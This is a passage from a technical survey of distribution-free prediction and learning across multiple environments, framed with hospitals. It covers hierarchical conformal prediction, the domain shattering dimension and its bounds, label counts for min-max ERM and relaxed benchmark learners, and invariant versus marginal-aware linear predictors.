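*Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) uses all the records. Its method, hierarchical conformal prediction (HCP), gives each of the m + 1 hospitals, including the new one, a weight of 1/(m + 1), split equally among its records. The new hospital's scores are unknown, so HCP sets them to infinity and uses the 1 − α quantile of the weighted scores as its threshold. Let T be the quantile we would get with the new hospital's actual scores. Reordering the hospitals, or the records within a hospital, changes neither T nor the joint distribution of the data. The new patient's score is therefore as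 likely to be at or below T as the score of a record drawn at random according to the weights, and that probability is at least 1 − α. Replacing the actual scores with infinity can only raise the threshold, so HCP's coverage is also at least 1 − α. If there are no ties, the coverage is at most 1 − α + 2/(m + 1).

With few hospitals, the infinite scores make the intervals wide. For example, with ten calibration hospitals and 90% coverage, T is the 99% quantile of the observed scores. Lee and colleagues compared HCP with three methods from Dunn and colleagues in a simulation with a target coverage of 80%. One of these methods averages the groups' score distributions but does not account for the new group. Another, double conformal, takes the 1 − α/2 quantile within each group and then the 1 − α/2 quantile of those values across groups. The brackets give the mean interval width.

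| Method | 10 calibration groups of 2 | 50 calibration groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| HCP | 85.5% (5.42) | 81.3% (3.84) |
| One record per group | 81.8% (4.82) | 80.5% (3.85) |
| No allowance for the new group | 76.6% (4.36) | 79.5% (3.69) |
| Double conformal | 89.4% (5.75) | 96.3% (6.34) |

### Coverage within most environments

This kind of coverage is again an average, so intervals with 90% coverage might contain the true value for every patient at 90% of hospitals and for no patient at the rest. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (Duchi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines (α, δ)-coverage, which requires that the prediction sets miss more than a fraction α of the patients observed at the new hospital with probability at most δ.

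For each calibration hospital, the split method computes S_i, the ⌈(1 − α)(n_i + 1)⌉-th smallest of the hospital's n_i scores. The threshold is the ⌈(1 − δ)(m + 1)⌉-th smallest of the S_i. The new hospital's own S is exchangeable with the others, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the prediction sets cover at least a fraction 1 − α of that hospital's patients. The proof treats each hospital's data set as a single draw, so patients within a hospital need not be independent.

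The guarantee now requires m ≥ 1/δ − 1 calibration hospitals, however many patients each one has. As before, δ is an average over the possible calibration hospitals. With the largest S_i as the threshold, nine hospitals are enough for δ = 0.1, but they only let us conclude with 95% confidence that at most 28% of hospitals are bad. With 29 hospitals and the same threshold, that bound falls to 10%.

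Duchi and colleagues tested the method on predicting dopamine concentrations from electrode currents, with 15 electrodes as environments and about 20,000 readings from each. They used five electrodes at a time for training and calibration. When they set δ below 0.33, the method returned the entire possible range, 0 to 2,000 nanomolar. The split left only two or three electrodes for calibration, and three are too few for any δ below 0.25. A jackknife version, which leaves out one environment at a time and so uses every environment for both training and calibration, gave shorter intervals. In another test, with 50 camera traps as environments and animal species as labels, the split method gave smaller sets than the jackknife.

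For small δ, one unusual hospital can determine the threshold for all hospitals. If a few labelled records from the new hospital are available, Duchi and colleagues use them to estimate the typical size of its residuals and rescale the threshold. They also prove that, without assumptions about the distributions, no method can guarantee coverage conditional on the particular environment, although approximate guarantees are possible.

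HCP can't simply add a few labelled records from the new hospital to its calibration data. The number of those records depends on when the prediction is made, while the other hospitals' sample sizes come from some other process, so the hospitals are no longer exchangeable. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) restores exchangeability by picking a random "donor" among the hospitals with more records than the new one. The method assigns the donor's sample size to the new hospital and removes the donor from the calibration data. It uses half of the new hospital's records to adapt the predictor and adds the scores of the other half to the calibration scores. Only the records still missing from the assigned total are given infinite scores. Coverage remains at least 1 − α, provided that sample sizes are unrelated to the hospitals' distributions.

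This can reduce the number of hospitals needed. Suppose every calibration hospital has 30 records and the new one has 20. Adapting the predictor uses ten of the new hospital's records, which leaves ten known scores and ten infinite ones, so the infinite scores carry half their usual weight. A finite 95% interval then requires ten calibration hospitals, including the donor, instead of 19.

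## How many environments are needed

The union bound that gave 94 hospitals for 1,000 candidate tools does not work for an infinite class, such as all linear rules or all settings of a neural network's weights. In 2025, Dwork and colleagues introduced a dimension that replaces the number of candidates and determines, up to logarithmic factors, how many environments a learner needs.

### A tolerable predictor that pooling can miss

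The only assumption is that the class H contains a hypothesis h* with a tolerable error, such as 30% or less, in every environment that Q can produce. h* need not be the best hypothesis in any of them, and the environments can otherwise differ in any way. The learner must find a hypothesis whose bad-environment rate is small at a threshold τ somewhat above the worst error of h*.

Pooling can fail at this even with unlimited data. Suppose H contains two tools. The first has an error of 30% at every hospital, while the second has an error of 0 at half of all hospitals and 50% at the other half. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so pooling selects it once the sample is large enough. But at τ = 0.35, the second tool's bad-environment rate is 50%, while the first tool's is 0. If the error rates at the sampled hospitals are known exactly, adding hospitals makes this mistake more likely,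 since pooling selects the second tool 62% of the time with ten hospitals and 97% of the time with 100.

Min-max ERM instead chooses the hypothesis whose largest measured error over the training environments is smallest:

ĥ = argmin_{h∈H} max_i R̂_i(h),

where R̂_i(h) is the error of h on the labelled examples from the i-th environment. In the example, it goes wrong only if all the sampled hospitals are ones where the second tool makes no errors. With ten hospitals, the probability of that is 1 in 1,024.

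### The domain shattering dimension

With more than two hypotheses, some may do well at every training hospital by luck but badly elsewhere. The number of hospitals needed to rule these out depends on which combinations of success and failure the hypothesis class can produce across hospitals.

Fix a family G of environments, a threshold τ and a margin α. H shatters a set S of environments from G if, for every subset E of S, some hypothesis h_E in H satisfies

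R_e(h_E) < τ − α for every e in E, and R_e(h_E) > τ for every e in S but not in E.

The domain shattering dimension d is the size of the largest set of environments that H shatters. The definition resembles that of the VC dimension, with environments in place of patients and "low error" and "high error" in place of the two labels. Errors between τ − α and τ count as neither. If H shatters a set of hospitals, low error at some of them implies nothing about the rest, because H contains a hypothesis with low error at those hospitals and high error at all the others.

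Two hospitals are enough for an example. Take τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so that a low error is below 20% and a high one above 30%. A blood marker takes whole-number readings from 0 to 5, and the hypotheses are the four rules "ill if the reading is at least i", for i from 1 to 4. At both hospitals, patients with a reading of 0 are healthy and those with a reading of 5 are ill, so every rule diagnoses them correctly. The other patients are as follows:

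- At hospital A, 40% of patients have a reading of 2, and all of them are ill.
- At hospital B, 18% have a reading of 1 and are ill, and another 18% have a reading of 3 and are healthy.

| Rule | Error at A | Error at B | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill if at least 1 | 0% | 18% | low, low |
| Ill if at least 2 | 0% | 36% | low, high |
| Ill if at least 3 | 40% | 36% | high, high |
| Ill if at least 4 | 40% | 18% | high, low |

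All four patterns occur, so these rules shatter the two hospitals and d is at least 2. The VC dimension of the rules is only 1, so the domain shattering dimension can exceed the VC dimension.

The value of d can also be much smaller. If G contains a single environment, d is at most 1, no matter how rich the class is. If the hypotheses disagree only about children and every hospital in G treats only adults, then all hypotheses have the same error at any given hospital, and d is 0.

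The older fat-shattering dimension, which Kearns and Schapire introduced to learning theory in 1994, also applies to real-valued functions, such as those that map each environment e to the error R_e(h) of a hypothesis h. It allows a separate threshold r_i for each environment. At scale α, it is the largest number of environments whose thresholds can be chosen so that, for every subset of them, some hypothesis has an error of at least r_i + α/2 in each environment in the subset and at most r_i − α/2 in each of the others.

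The fat-shattering dimension overestimates the number of environments needed because its thresholds can be chosen freely. Suppose there are infinitely many hospitals, and the hypotheses in the class produce every combination of 5% and 15% errors across them. Setting every threshold r_i to 10% shows that the fat-shattering dimension at scale 0.1 is infinite. But a team that accepts errors of up to 30% can pick any hypothesis without visiting a hospital, and the domain shattering dimension at τ = 0.3 is 0.

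Dwork and colleagues' second reason for avoiding the older dimension was that known results about it lost a constant factor in the margin. That factor was at least ten in a 1997 theorem, and a later result reduced it to just above two. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues, 2026) has since removed the loss for uniform convergence of averages, but the problem of varying thresholds remains.

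### The upper bound for min-max ERM

**Theorem.** Suppose that R_e(h*) ≤ τ − α − 2ε in every environment, and that every measured error in the training environments is within ε of the true one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N environments, the bad-environment rate of ĥ at threshold τ is at most of order

(d log²N + log(1/δ))/N.

The condition on measured errors concerns the number of labels per environment. The proof is otherwise about environments alone.

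The hypothesis ĥ has low error in every training environment, because

R_i(ĥ) < R̂_i(ĥ) + ε ≤ max_j R̂_j(ĥ) + ε ≤ max_j R̂_j(h*) + ε < max_j R_j(h*) + 2ε ≤ τ − α.

The middle step holds because ĥ minimizes the largest measured error. We must still show that, with high probability, no hypothesis in H has error below τ − α in all N training environments but error above τ in more than a fraction γ of all environments.

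Each hypothesis h defines a partial function f_h on environments, where f_h(e) is 1 if R_e(h) > τ, 0 if R_e(h) < τ − α, and undefined otherwise. Alon, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) developed a learning theory for partial functions in *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes*. In their theory, a class shatters a set of points if it produces every pattern of 0s and 1s on the set, with no undefined values. The VC dimension of the functions f_h is therefore d.

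We draw a second sample of N environments from Q. If some h has a bad-environment rate above γ, then with probability at least one half, f_h = 1 on at least ⌊γN⌋ environments in the second sample. So the probability that some such h has f_h = 0 on the whole first sample is at most twice the probability that some f_h is 0 on the whole first sample and 1 on at least ⌊γN⌋ environments in the second. This last event depends only on the 2N sampled environments, so the rest of G no longer matters.

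For ordinary functions, Sauer's lemma says that a class of VC dimension d produces at most about (2N)^d patterns on 2N points. This is false for partial functions. For example, the partial functions whose only defined value is 0 have VC dimension 0, but there are 2^{2N} of them on 2N points, since each point can be defined or undefined. Alon and colleagues instead count how many complete functions are needed for every f_h to agree with at least one of them wherever f_h is defined. In this example, the function that is 0 everywhere is enough.

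The complete functions are built by a kind of majority vote. The procedure goes through the 2N environments in a fixed order, keeping a list of candidate partial functions that starts with the whole class. At each environment, it forms one group from the candidates with value 0 and another from those with value 1, then records the value whose group shatters more sets. If f_h is defined there and has the other value, the procedure corrects the entry and keeps only the candidates that share f_h's value.

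Each correction at least halves the number of sets that the remaining candidates shatter. The full list shatters every set that either group shatters, and if both groups shatter a set, the full list also shatters that set with the current environment added. The full list's count is therefore at least the sum of the two groups' counts, and a correction keeps the group with the smaller count. No shattered set has more than d members, so the initial count is at most about (2N)^d, and there are at most about d log₂(2N) corrections. The positions of the corrections determine the complete function, so there are at most (2N)^(O(d log N)) complete functions.

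**Shuffling.** Fix the 2N environments and one complete function that is 1 on K of them. Now decide at random which N form the first sample. The probability that all K land in the second is at most 2^{−K}, much as if each had tossed a coin. Adding this up over all M complete functions, with K at least γN, bounds the probability of failure by 2M × 2^{−γN}, ignoring rounding. This is at most δ when γ is log₂(2M/δ)/N, and since log M is of order d log²N, the theorem follows. ∎

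Dwork and colleagues use looser inequalities for the second sample and the shuffle, which affects only the constant. With the inequalities above, it is possible to compute the bound exactly. Here it is for d = 5 and δ = 0.05, next to the leading term d ln²N/N with its constant set to 1:

| Environments | Leading term | Bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
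| 100,000 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

The theorem requires about 5,300 environments to guarantee a rate of 10%, while the pass-all test of a finished tool requires 29. The theorem requires more because it covers every hypothesis in the class in advance, including ones that training would be unlikely to select. A team that can run the test will usually learn more about its tool from the test than from the theorem.

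Ignoring logarithmic factors, the bound shrinks as 1/N, whereas the bounds on the average risk shrink as 1/√N. The faster rate is possible because h* has a low error in every environment. The learner can therefore reject any hypothesis that fails in even one environment, without estimating how often it fails.

One of the two factors of log N comes from the count of complete functions. Alon and colleagues prove that some partial classes of VC dimension 1 need nearly as many complete functions as their construction uses. So reducing this count can't remove the extra factor in general, though a different kind of proof might.

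Alon and colleagues also show that ERM can fail for partial functions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because they treat undefined values differently. They count an undefined prediction as an error, so a function that fits the data can still fail by being undefined on most new points. Here "undefined" means an error between τ − α and τ, which the team has already agreed to accept.

Min-max ERM uses neither τ nor α, so a team can choose them after training. If h* has an error of at most 20% everywhere and ε is negligible, the team can ask how often ĥ's error exceeds 21%, with α = 0.01, or 30%, with α = 0.1. The dimension never increases as τ rises with τ − α fixed, so the theorem gives the same or a lower bad-environment rate for the 30% threshold. The argument also works for regression and multiclass classification with a suitable definition of error.

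The assumption about h* matters more in practice. The proof requires it only at the training hospitals. If every hypothesis fails at one hospital in 10,000, a sample of 1,000 contains no such hospital about 90% of the time, and the proof still holds. But suppose the sample includes one hospital where no hypothesis has an error below 45%, perhaps because the hospital miscodes its diagnoses. Every hypothesis then has a largest error of at least 45%, so min-max ERM may choose a tool with 40% error at the other 999 hospitals over one with 10%.

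### The lower bound and the family it needs

No lower bound proportional to d on the number of training environments holds for every class H and every family G, because the learner is allowed to know G and lacks only the distribution Q over it. Suppose each hospital's records include its name, so that no input can come from two hospitals. The learner can then choose in advance a predictor that uses the name to apply the best rule for that hospital. It needs no training environments, even though H may shatter every hospital in G.

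Dwork and colleagues therefore add a few environments to G. Let e_1 to e_d be environments that H shatters, and let e_0 be one where every hypothesis in H has zero error. (For e_0, it is enough that one possible input gets the same label from every hypothesis.) For each e_i, they add a counterpart e_i′ that draws from e_0 with probability 1 − λ and otherwise from e_i with the label reversed, where

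λ = (τ − α)/(1 − τ).

With τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, λ is 2/7. A hypothesis in H with error r in e_i has error (2/7)(1 − r) in e_i′, so one that fails in e_i, with r above 30%, has error below 20% in e_i′. No predictor, whether in H or not, can have error below 2/9, or about 22.2%, in both environments. The additions leave the domain shattering dimension at d.

We can construct a hard problem by tossing a coin for each i to decide whether Q can produce e_i or e_i′. Q produces e_0 with probability 1 − 4γ and each of the d chosen environments with probability 4γ/d. Because H shatters the original d environments, some hypothesis has an error below 20% in all d chosen environments, whichever way the coins land.

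A learner that has not seen version i can only guess which one Q contains. Its predictor has an error of at least 22.2% in one of the two, so it fails in the actual one with probability at least one half. If more than half of the d environments are missing from the sample, then with probability at least one half the learner fails in at least half of the missing ones, and its bad-environment rate is above γ. A learner that succeeds with probability above 3/4 must therefore usually see at least half of them. But N draws contain only 4γN of them on average, and by Markov's inequality at most 8γN with probability at least one half. So 8γN has to be at least d/2, or

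N ≥ d/(16γ).

A similar argument, based on the chance that the sample contains nothing but e_0, adds a term of order log(1/δ)/γ.

The learner in this proof has complete knowledge of each environment it draws, so extra labels can't help. A different learner in the 2026 paper by Dwork and colleagues needs fewer labels in total, but the number of environments must still grow with d.

The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor and a factor of log²N, but for d = 5 and γ = 0.1 the lower bound is only four environments and the upper bound is about 5,300. The two bounds also use slightly different error targets. In this example, the upper bound is for an error of at most 30%, while the lower bound applies only to learners with a target below 22.2%. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge the need to extend G and the difference in thresholds. The 2024 lower bound by Wang and colleagues had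 neither complication, but it concerned excess average error.

Dwork and colleagues also ask whether unlabelled data from the new environment could reduce the number of training environments below d. Their hard problem doesn't answer this question, because a learner with enough unlabelled inputs could distinguish e_i from e_i′. Five sevenths of the inputs in e_i′ come from e_0, so the two environments have different marginals. A lower bound for marginal transfer learning would require pairs of environments with the same marginal.

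### How the dimension compares with the VC dimension

For a class of VC dimension v, the domain shattering dimension is at most of order v × log(1/α) for any family of environments. Every class learnable in the ordinary sense is therefore also learnable across environments, provided that some hypothesis does tolerably well in all of them.

The logarithm is easiest to understand for threshold rules on one blood marker, where v = 1. Suppose these rules shatter k hospitals. That takes 2^k thresholds, one for each pattern of low and high errors. Put them in increasing order. Between one threshold and the next, the pattern changes, so the error of at least one hospital goes from below τ − α to above τ or the other way. Only patients with readings between the two thresholds get a different diagnosis, so they must make up more than a share α of that hospital's patients. The intervals between thresholds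 don't overlap, so each hospital can have fewer than 1/α such changes. Together the k hospitals need at least 2^k − 1, which gives

2^k − 1 < k/α.

So k is at most 5 for α = 0.1, 9 for α = 0.01 and 13 for α = 0.001.

For a general class, Dwork and colleagues reduce the problem to counting labellings. If H shatters k environments, it contains 2^k hypotheses, any two of which differ in error by more than α in at least one of the environments. Suppose we draw order k/α² examples from each environment, enough that the measured errors of all 2^k hypotheses are within α/2 of the true ones. Any two of these hypotheses then have different measured errors in some environment, so they label the combined sample differently. This sample has n_tot examples, of order k²/α², and by Sauer's lemma a class of VC dimension v can label it in at most about (e × n_tot/v)^v ways, where e ≈ 2.718. This number must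 be at least 2^k, and taking logarithms shows that k is at most of order v × log(1/α).

A construction by Dwork and colleagues attains this order. In its building block, half of a hospital's patients have a reading of 0, and 10% of those are ill. The other half are spread evenly over m higher readings, where m is odd. They are all ill at the first of these readings, all healthy at the second, and so on. As the threshold moves up one reading at a time, the error alternates between 0.3 − 1/(4m) and 0.3 + 1/(4m), or between 29% and 31% when m is 25. Dwork and colleagues choose which readings each hospital's patients have so that its error switches between low and high wherever the list of 2^k patterns requires. This shatters at least four hospitals at α = 0.01 and seven at α = 0.001. For a VC dimension of v, they use v copies of the marker, each with its own threshold and hospitals.

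These hospitals are very artificial, since a slightly higher reading keeps reversing the diagnosis. Markers are usually used because illness becomes steadily more likely as the reading rises, and in that case the error can only fall and then rise as the threshold increases.

### Environments that resemble one another

The dimension is also small when the environments fall into a few groups of similar ones. The distance between two environments e and e′ is the largest value of |R_e(h) − R_{e′}(h)| over hypotheses h with an error of at most τ in at least one of the two. Hypotheses with an error above τ in both don't count, because min-max ERM will not select them. Without that restriction, the distance is the H-divergence, a standard measure in the theory of domain adaptation.

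If every environment in G is within α/2 of one of c reference environments, then d is at most c. If a hypothesis has error below τ − α in one environment, its error is below τ − α/2 in the nearest reference environment and below τ in every other environment within α/2 of that reference. A shattered set can therefore contain at most one environment from each group that shares a reference. If the hospitals form 12 such groups, d is at most 12, even if the hypothesis class has a very large VC dimension.

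Dwork and colleagues give an example with a single group. Suppose all hospitals diagnose by the same standard, and every kind of patient is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times as common at each hospital as at one reference hospital. If the error is 30% at either a given hospital or the reference, it is then at most 33.3% at the other, so each hospital is within 3.3 percentage points of the reference. For any margin of at least 6.7 points, d is at most 1, and seeing one hospital is enough.

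The learner doesn't have to know the groups or estimate any distances, because min-max ERM uses neither. But anyone who gives a value for d has to justify a claim about hospitals that nobody has sampled.

### Can anyone compute it?

Dwork and colleagues note that the domain shattering dimension, like the VC dimension, is generally difficult to compute. For neural networks, the difficulty is even greater. A network's VC dimension usually grows at least in proportion to its number of weights, so for a network with a million weights, the bound based on VC dimension requires millions of environments. Calculating the domain shattering dimension directly would require a description of every environment in G, but a team has samples from only N of them.

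A team could look for shattered sets among its own hospitals. For three hospitals, it would train eight networks, one for each subset, to be accurate at the hospitals in that subset and inaccurate at the others. If all eight succeed on held-out patients, d is probably at least 3. Ten hospitals would take 1,024 networks, and a failure would not show that the set can't be shattered, since a better training run might have succeeded.

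Such a search would probably succeed too often. Müller and colleagues showed experimentally that a single image can be enough to identify its environment. If a network can tell which hospital produced a scan, it can also label scans correctly for some hospitals and incorrectly for the rest. A sufficiently flexible class of networks would then shatter any set of recognizable hospitals, and d would be as large as the number of hospitals in the family. The upper bound would be vacuous, because it has to allow for a network that is right at every training hospital and wrong everywhere else. The team may still need far fewer hospitals than d suggests, because recognizable hospitals are close to the case of disjoint inputs, where the dimension can greatly overstate the number required, and because ordinary training may rarely find such a network.

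A smaller class, such as networks that can't detect which scanner took an image, could have a much lower dimension. But it might also exclude every hypothesis with a tolerable error at all hospitals, and then the theorem would not apply. Dwork and colleagues leave open how to choose among several candidate classes. The training data provide a partial check. If even ĥ has a measured error of 45% at some hospital, the class probably contains no h* with an error of 30% everywhere.

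## How many labelled examples are needed

The guarantee for min-max ERM is stated in terms of the number of environments, and it assumes that every measured error in them is within ε of the true error. Achieving that accuracy requires enough labelled examples, which can be scarcer than environments. For example, a hospital may readily share its patients' test results, but a doctor still has to confirm each diagnosis.

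### The cost of measuring every error

For a class of VC dimension v, Dwork and colleagues get this accuracy from uniform convergence. It takes on the order of

(v + log(N/δ)) / ε²

labels from each environment. The total is N times as large, so at a fixed accuracy it grows at least in proportion to N × v.

Suppose that v = 10, N = 1,000, and some hypothesis h* has at most 10% error at every hospital. We want a hypothesis with at most 20% error at every training hospital. The output of min-max ERM can exceed h*'s worst error by up to 2ε, so ε has to be 0.05. At 95% confidence, and with the constant set to 1, the formula gives about 8,000 labels per hospital, or 8 million in total.

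Min-max ERM needs this accuracy because it uses only the largest measured error, which chance inflates. If a hypothesis has a true error of 10% at each of 1,000 hospitals, its largest measured error with 100 labels per hospital will typically be about 21%.

### Strict and relaxed benchmark sets

Dwork and colleagues (2026) reduce the total number of labelled examples needed by accepting hypotheses whose error exceeds a threshold β in a small share of the training environments, up to a limit γ.

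- The **strict benchmark set** contains every hypothesis in H with an error of at most β in all N training environments.
- The **relaxed benchmark set** contains every hypothesis in H with an error above β in at most γN of them.

The sets are defined by true errors, so the learner can't directly tell which hypotheses are in them. In the example, min-max ERM finds a member of the strict set for β = 0.2. The relaxed set with γ = 0.1 also includes a tool that fails at 100 of the 1,000 hospitals, no matter how large its errors are there.

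### From the training environments to a new one

Membership in the relaxed set also has implications for new environments. Let η be a small extra allowance on the error, and let d be the domain shattering dimension at threshold β + η with margin η/2.

**Theorem.** With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of N environments, every hypothesis in the relaxed set has a bad-environment rate at threshold β + η of at most

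γ + C(√(γa) + a), where a = (d log²(2N) + log(2/δ))/N

and C is a numerical constant.

With γ = 0, this bound has the same order as the one for min-max ERM. The new term √(γa) reflects ordinary sampling error. If a hypothesis fails at a small share γ of all hospitals, the share of failures in a sample of N hospitals has a standard deviation of about √(γ/N).

The proof again draws a second sample of N environments and shuffles the two. It counts errors above β as failures in the first sample, but only errors above β + η in the second, so errors in between can only raise a hypothesis's training failure count. For each complete function, a random shuffle puts at most γN failures in the first sample and more than (γ + s/2)N in the second with probability at most exp(−Ns²/(32(γ + s))). Summing this bound over all the complete functions and solving for s gives the theorem.

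For d = 5, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with C set to 1, the bound is 56% with 1,000 environments, 22% with 10,000 and 13% with 100,000.

The theorem limits the failure rate of each hypothesis in the set separately. Different hypotheses may fail at different hospitals, so at any given new hospital at least one may well fail. This doesn't affect a learner that outputs a single hypothesis, even if it chooses that hypothesis after seeing the data.

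### Random environments and small batches

The learner still has to find a member of the relaxed set. Suppose h* has an error of at most α in every training environment, with α < β. (Here α is an error level, not the margin of the previous section.) The learner works as follows:

1. Pick one of the N training environments at random and draw m labelled examples from it.
2. Give a strike to every hypothesis whose error on this batch exceeds (α + β)/2.
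3. Repeat until there are T batches, picking the environment afresh each time, and return the hypothesis with the fewest strikes.

With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, a hypothesis gets a strike when its error on a batch exceeds 15%. A hypothesis outside the relaxed set has an error above 20% in more than a fraction γ of the training environments, so it should get a strike on more than a fraction γ of the batches.

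The proof takes m large enough that h* gets a strike with probability at most about γ/32, and that a hypothesis with an error above β in the chosen environment gets one with probability at least 7/8. Any hypothesis outside the relaxed set then collects strikes at 28 times the rate of h*, or faster. The required m is of order

β/(β − α)² × (1 + log(e/γ)/(1 + log(β/α))).

T must be large enough for the strike counts to reflect these rates for every hypothesis at once. How a hypothesis labels the mT examples determines its strikes, so Sauer's lemma limits the number of possible strike patterns. A T of order (v log(m/γ) + log(1/δ))/γ is therefore enough. Neither m nor T depends on N.

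The batches can't be tiny. With ten labels per batch, a hypothesis gets a strike if it makes at least two errors. If h* had an error of 10% at every hospital, it would get a strike from 26% of batches. A hypothesis with an error of 25% at 11% of hospitals and no errors elsewhere would get a strike from only 8% of batches, so the learner would prefer it to h*, even though it lies outside the relaxed set for γ = 0.1.

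Tolerating a few failures saves so many labels because rare failures take many labels to find. A hypothesis may fall outside the strict set because it fails at one hospital in 1,000. Only labels from that hospital can reveal the failure, and it could be any of them, so the learner has to test the hypothesis at all 1,000. A hypothesis outside the relaxed set fails at more than 100 of the 1,000, and 44 hospitals picked at random include at least one of those 99% of the time. Picking 44 would also be enough for a million hospitals, just as an opinion poll doesn't need a larger sample in a larger country.

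### Counting the labels

For the example with γ = 0.1, and with constants set to 1, the learner needs about 680 batches of 58 labels, or about 39,000 labels in total, compared with 8 million for min-max ERM.

The relaxation accounts for only part of this 200-fold reduction. Dwork and colleagues also give a learner for the strict set, which checks at each hospital whether a hypothesis's measured error exceeds 15%. Telling an error rate of 10% from one of 20% takes fewer labels than estimating every error to within five points, partly because low error rates fluctuate less from sample to sample. This learner needs about 1.0 million labels, so the sharper test accounts for a factor of eight and the relaxation for a factor of 26.

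These figures are rough, and 58 labels per batch is too few. If h* had an error of 10% everywhere, it would get a strike from 12% of such batches, which could be more than a hypothesis outside the relaxed set gets. For a finite class, we can calculate sufficient numbers with all constants included. The first row below uses Hoeffding's inequality, and the others use Chernoff's, which is sharper for low error rates. The last column is for a class of 1,000 hypotheses, which has a VC dimension of at most 9.

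| Procedure, with 1,000 hospitals | VC dimension 10, constants set to 1 | 1,000 hypotheses, constants included |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate every error to within 5 points | 8.0 million | 3.5 million |
| Tell 10% from 20% at every hospital | 1.0 million | 1.2 million |
| Random batches, γ = 0.1 | 39,000 | 94,000 |

The 94,000 labels come from 200 batches of 471. The saving over the first row is then 37-fold, which is still large.

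### What the relaxation costs

The theorem's bound on the bad-environment rate goes to zero as N grows for a member of the strict set, but it never falls below γ for a member of the relaxed set. A team that wants a rate of at most ζ therefore has to choose γ in proportion to ζ, and the number of labels then grows roughly as 1/ζ.

At γ = 0.01, another learner from the same paper needs fewer labels than random batches, about 190,000 with constants set to 1. It tests each hypothesis on every possible group of 11 hospitals, because any hypothesis outside the relaxed set has an error above β at every hospital in at least one such group. The label count does not include the computing time needed to check these groups, of which there are more than 10^25.

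Many environments are still needed under the relaxation. The transfer theorem requires N to grow with d, even though the learner may never visit most of the N hospitals. In the example, 680 random picks cover only about half of them.

When environments are easy to sample, each batch can come from a new hospital drawn from Q. The strike argument then applies to Q itself, because a hypothesis with a bad-environment rate above γ gets strikes at a rate of at least 7γ/8. The transfer theorem and its allowance η are no longer needed. For the class of 1,000 hypotheses, 200 hospitals with 471 labels each are enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the chosen hypothesis has an error above 20% at no more than 10% of all hospitals. For VC dimension 10, the formulas with constants set to 1 give about 770 hospitals with 60 labels each. The number of hospitals now depends on v instead of d, so the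 transfer theorem is more useful when d is much smaller than v.

### Whether the larger number is necessary

One analysis of min-max ERM requires the 8 million labels, but the procedure might succeed with fewer. Dwork and colleagues state that this number is not a lower bound for learning from sampled environments.

In multi-distribution learning, the list of N environments is fixed, and the learner's worst error over them must be within ε of the best achievable in the class. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a learner that must return a single hypothesis from the class needs on the order of vN/ε² labels in the worst case. If the learner may return a randomized predictor, which picks one of several hypotheses at random for each patient, then (v + N)/ε² labels are enough, up to logarithmic factors. Each of these hypotheses can fail at some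 hospitals, as long as not too many fail at the same hospital. The learner also saves labels by choosing which environments to sample next as it goes along.

Even the randomized learner needs some labelled examples from each environment, because it must perform well on all N of them. When environments are drawn from Q, the goal is only to limit the share of environments where the predictor performs badly, so the learner can leave some training hospitals unchecked.

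In *Metalearning with Very Few Samples Per Task*, Aliakbarpour, Bairaktari and colleagues (2023) study a different problem that needs far fewer labels per environment. In its simplest case, all hospitals can use the same risk score, a weighted sum of p test results, but each needs its own cutoff for diagnosing the disease. Two labelled patients per hospital are enough to learn the weights, provided that the right weights and cutoffs make no errors and the number of hospitals is of order p log(1/ε)/ε².

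Two labelled patients, one ill and one healthy, can count against a set of weights even though they are too few to estimate an error rate. If the ill patient has a lower score than the healthy one, no cutoff classifies both correctly. As in the batch learner, each environment gives one yes-or-no signal, and the learner picks the candidate with the fewest failures. When each hospital instead applies its own linear rule to k shared scores, Aliakbarpour and colleagues show that k + 2 labels per hospital are enough, though the number of hospitals in their bound grows exponentially with k. With k + 1 labels the problem is impossible, because some linear rule fits almost any k + 1 patients perfectly, whichever scores are used. A new hospital still needs labelled patients of its own to set its rule.

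## Invariant predictors compared with predictors fitted to the environment distribution

A predictor fitted to many hospitals can use any relation between inputs and labels that holds often enough under Q. Other research develops invariant predictors, which use only the relations that hold at every hospital, usually because they reflect what causes the illness. These predictors are somewhat less accurate at ordinary hospitals but may keep working at hospitals that would never be drawn from Q.

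### A linear example

Let Y be the severity of a patient's illness, X1 the patient's exposure to a toxin that causes the illness, and X2 a blood marker that the illness raises. At every hospital, X1 has variance 1 and

Y = X1 + noise of variance 2,
X2 = Y + noise of variance s.

All variables have mean zero, and X1 and the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed. Only s differs between hospitals, because some laboratories measure the marker more precisely than others. Eastwood and colleagues used a model of this form in their simulation.

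The linear predictor aX1 + bX2 has a mean squared error of

(1 − a − b)² + 2(1 − b)² + b²s.

Setting a = 1 − b removes the first term at every hospital, which leaves only b, the weight on the marker, to choose. Setting b = 0 gives the causal predictor, which predicts severity from exposure alone and has a risk of 2 at every hospital. If s averages 1 across hospitals, b = 2/3 gives the lowest average risk. That predictor has a risk of 2/9 + 4s/9, which averages 2/3 but exceeds 2 at any hospital where s is above 4.

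A predictor that also takes the hospital's marginal can do better than both. The best weight for a given hospital is 2/(2 + s), and X2 − X1 has variance 2 + s, so unlabelled patients are enough to find it:

f(P_X, x) = x1 + 2(x2 − x1) / Var(X2 − X1).

Its risk is 2s/(2 + s), which is below 2 for every s. Estimating the variance from 100 unlabelled patients adds only about 0.03 to the risk when s = 1.

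Suppose that under Q, s is 0.5 at 90% of hospitals and 5.5 at the other 10%. The last column of the table is for a hospital that Q cannot produce.

| Predictor | s = 0.5 | s = 5.5 | Average under Q | s = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal (b = 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Lowest average (b = 0.67) | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.67 | 9.11 |
| Lowest worst case under Q (b = 0.27) | 1.11 | 1.47 | 1.15 | 2.50 |
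| Reads s from the marginal | 0.40 | 1.47 | 0.51 | 1.82 |

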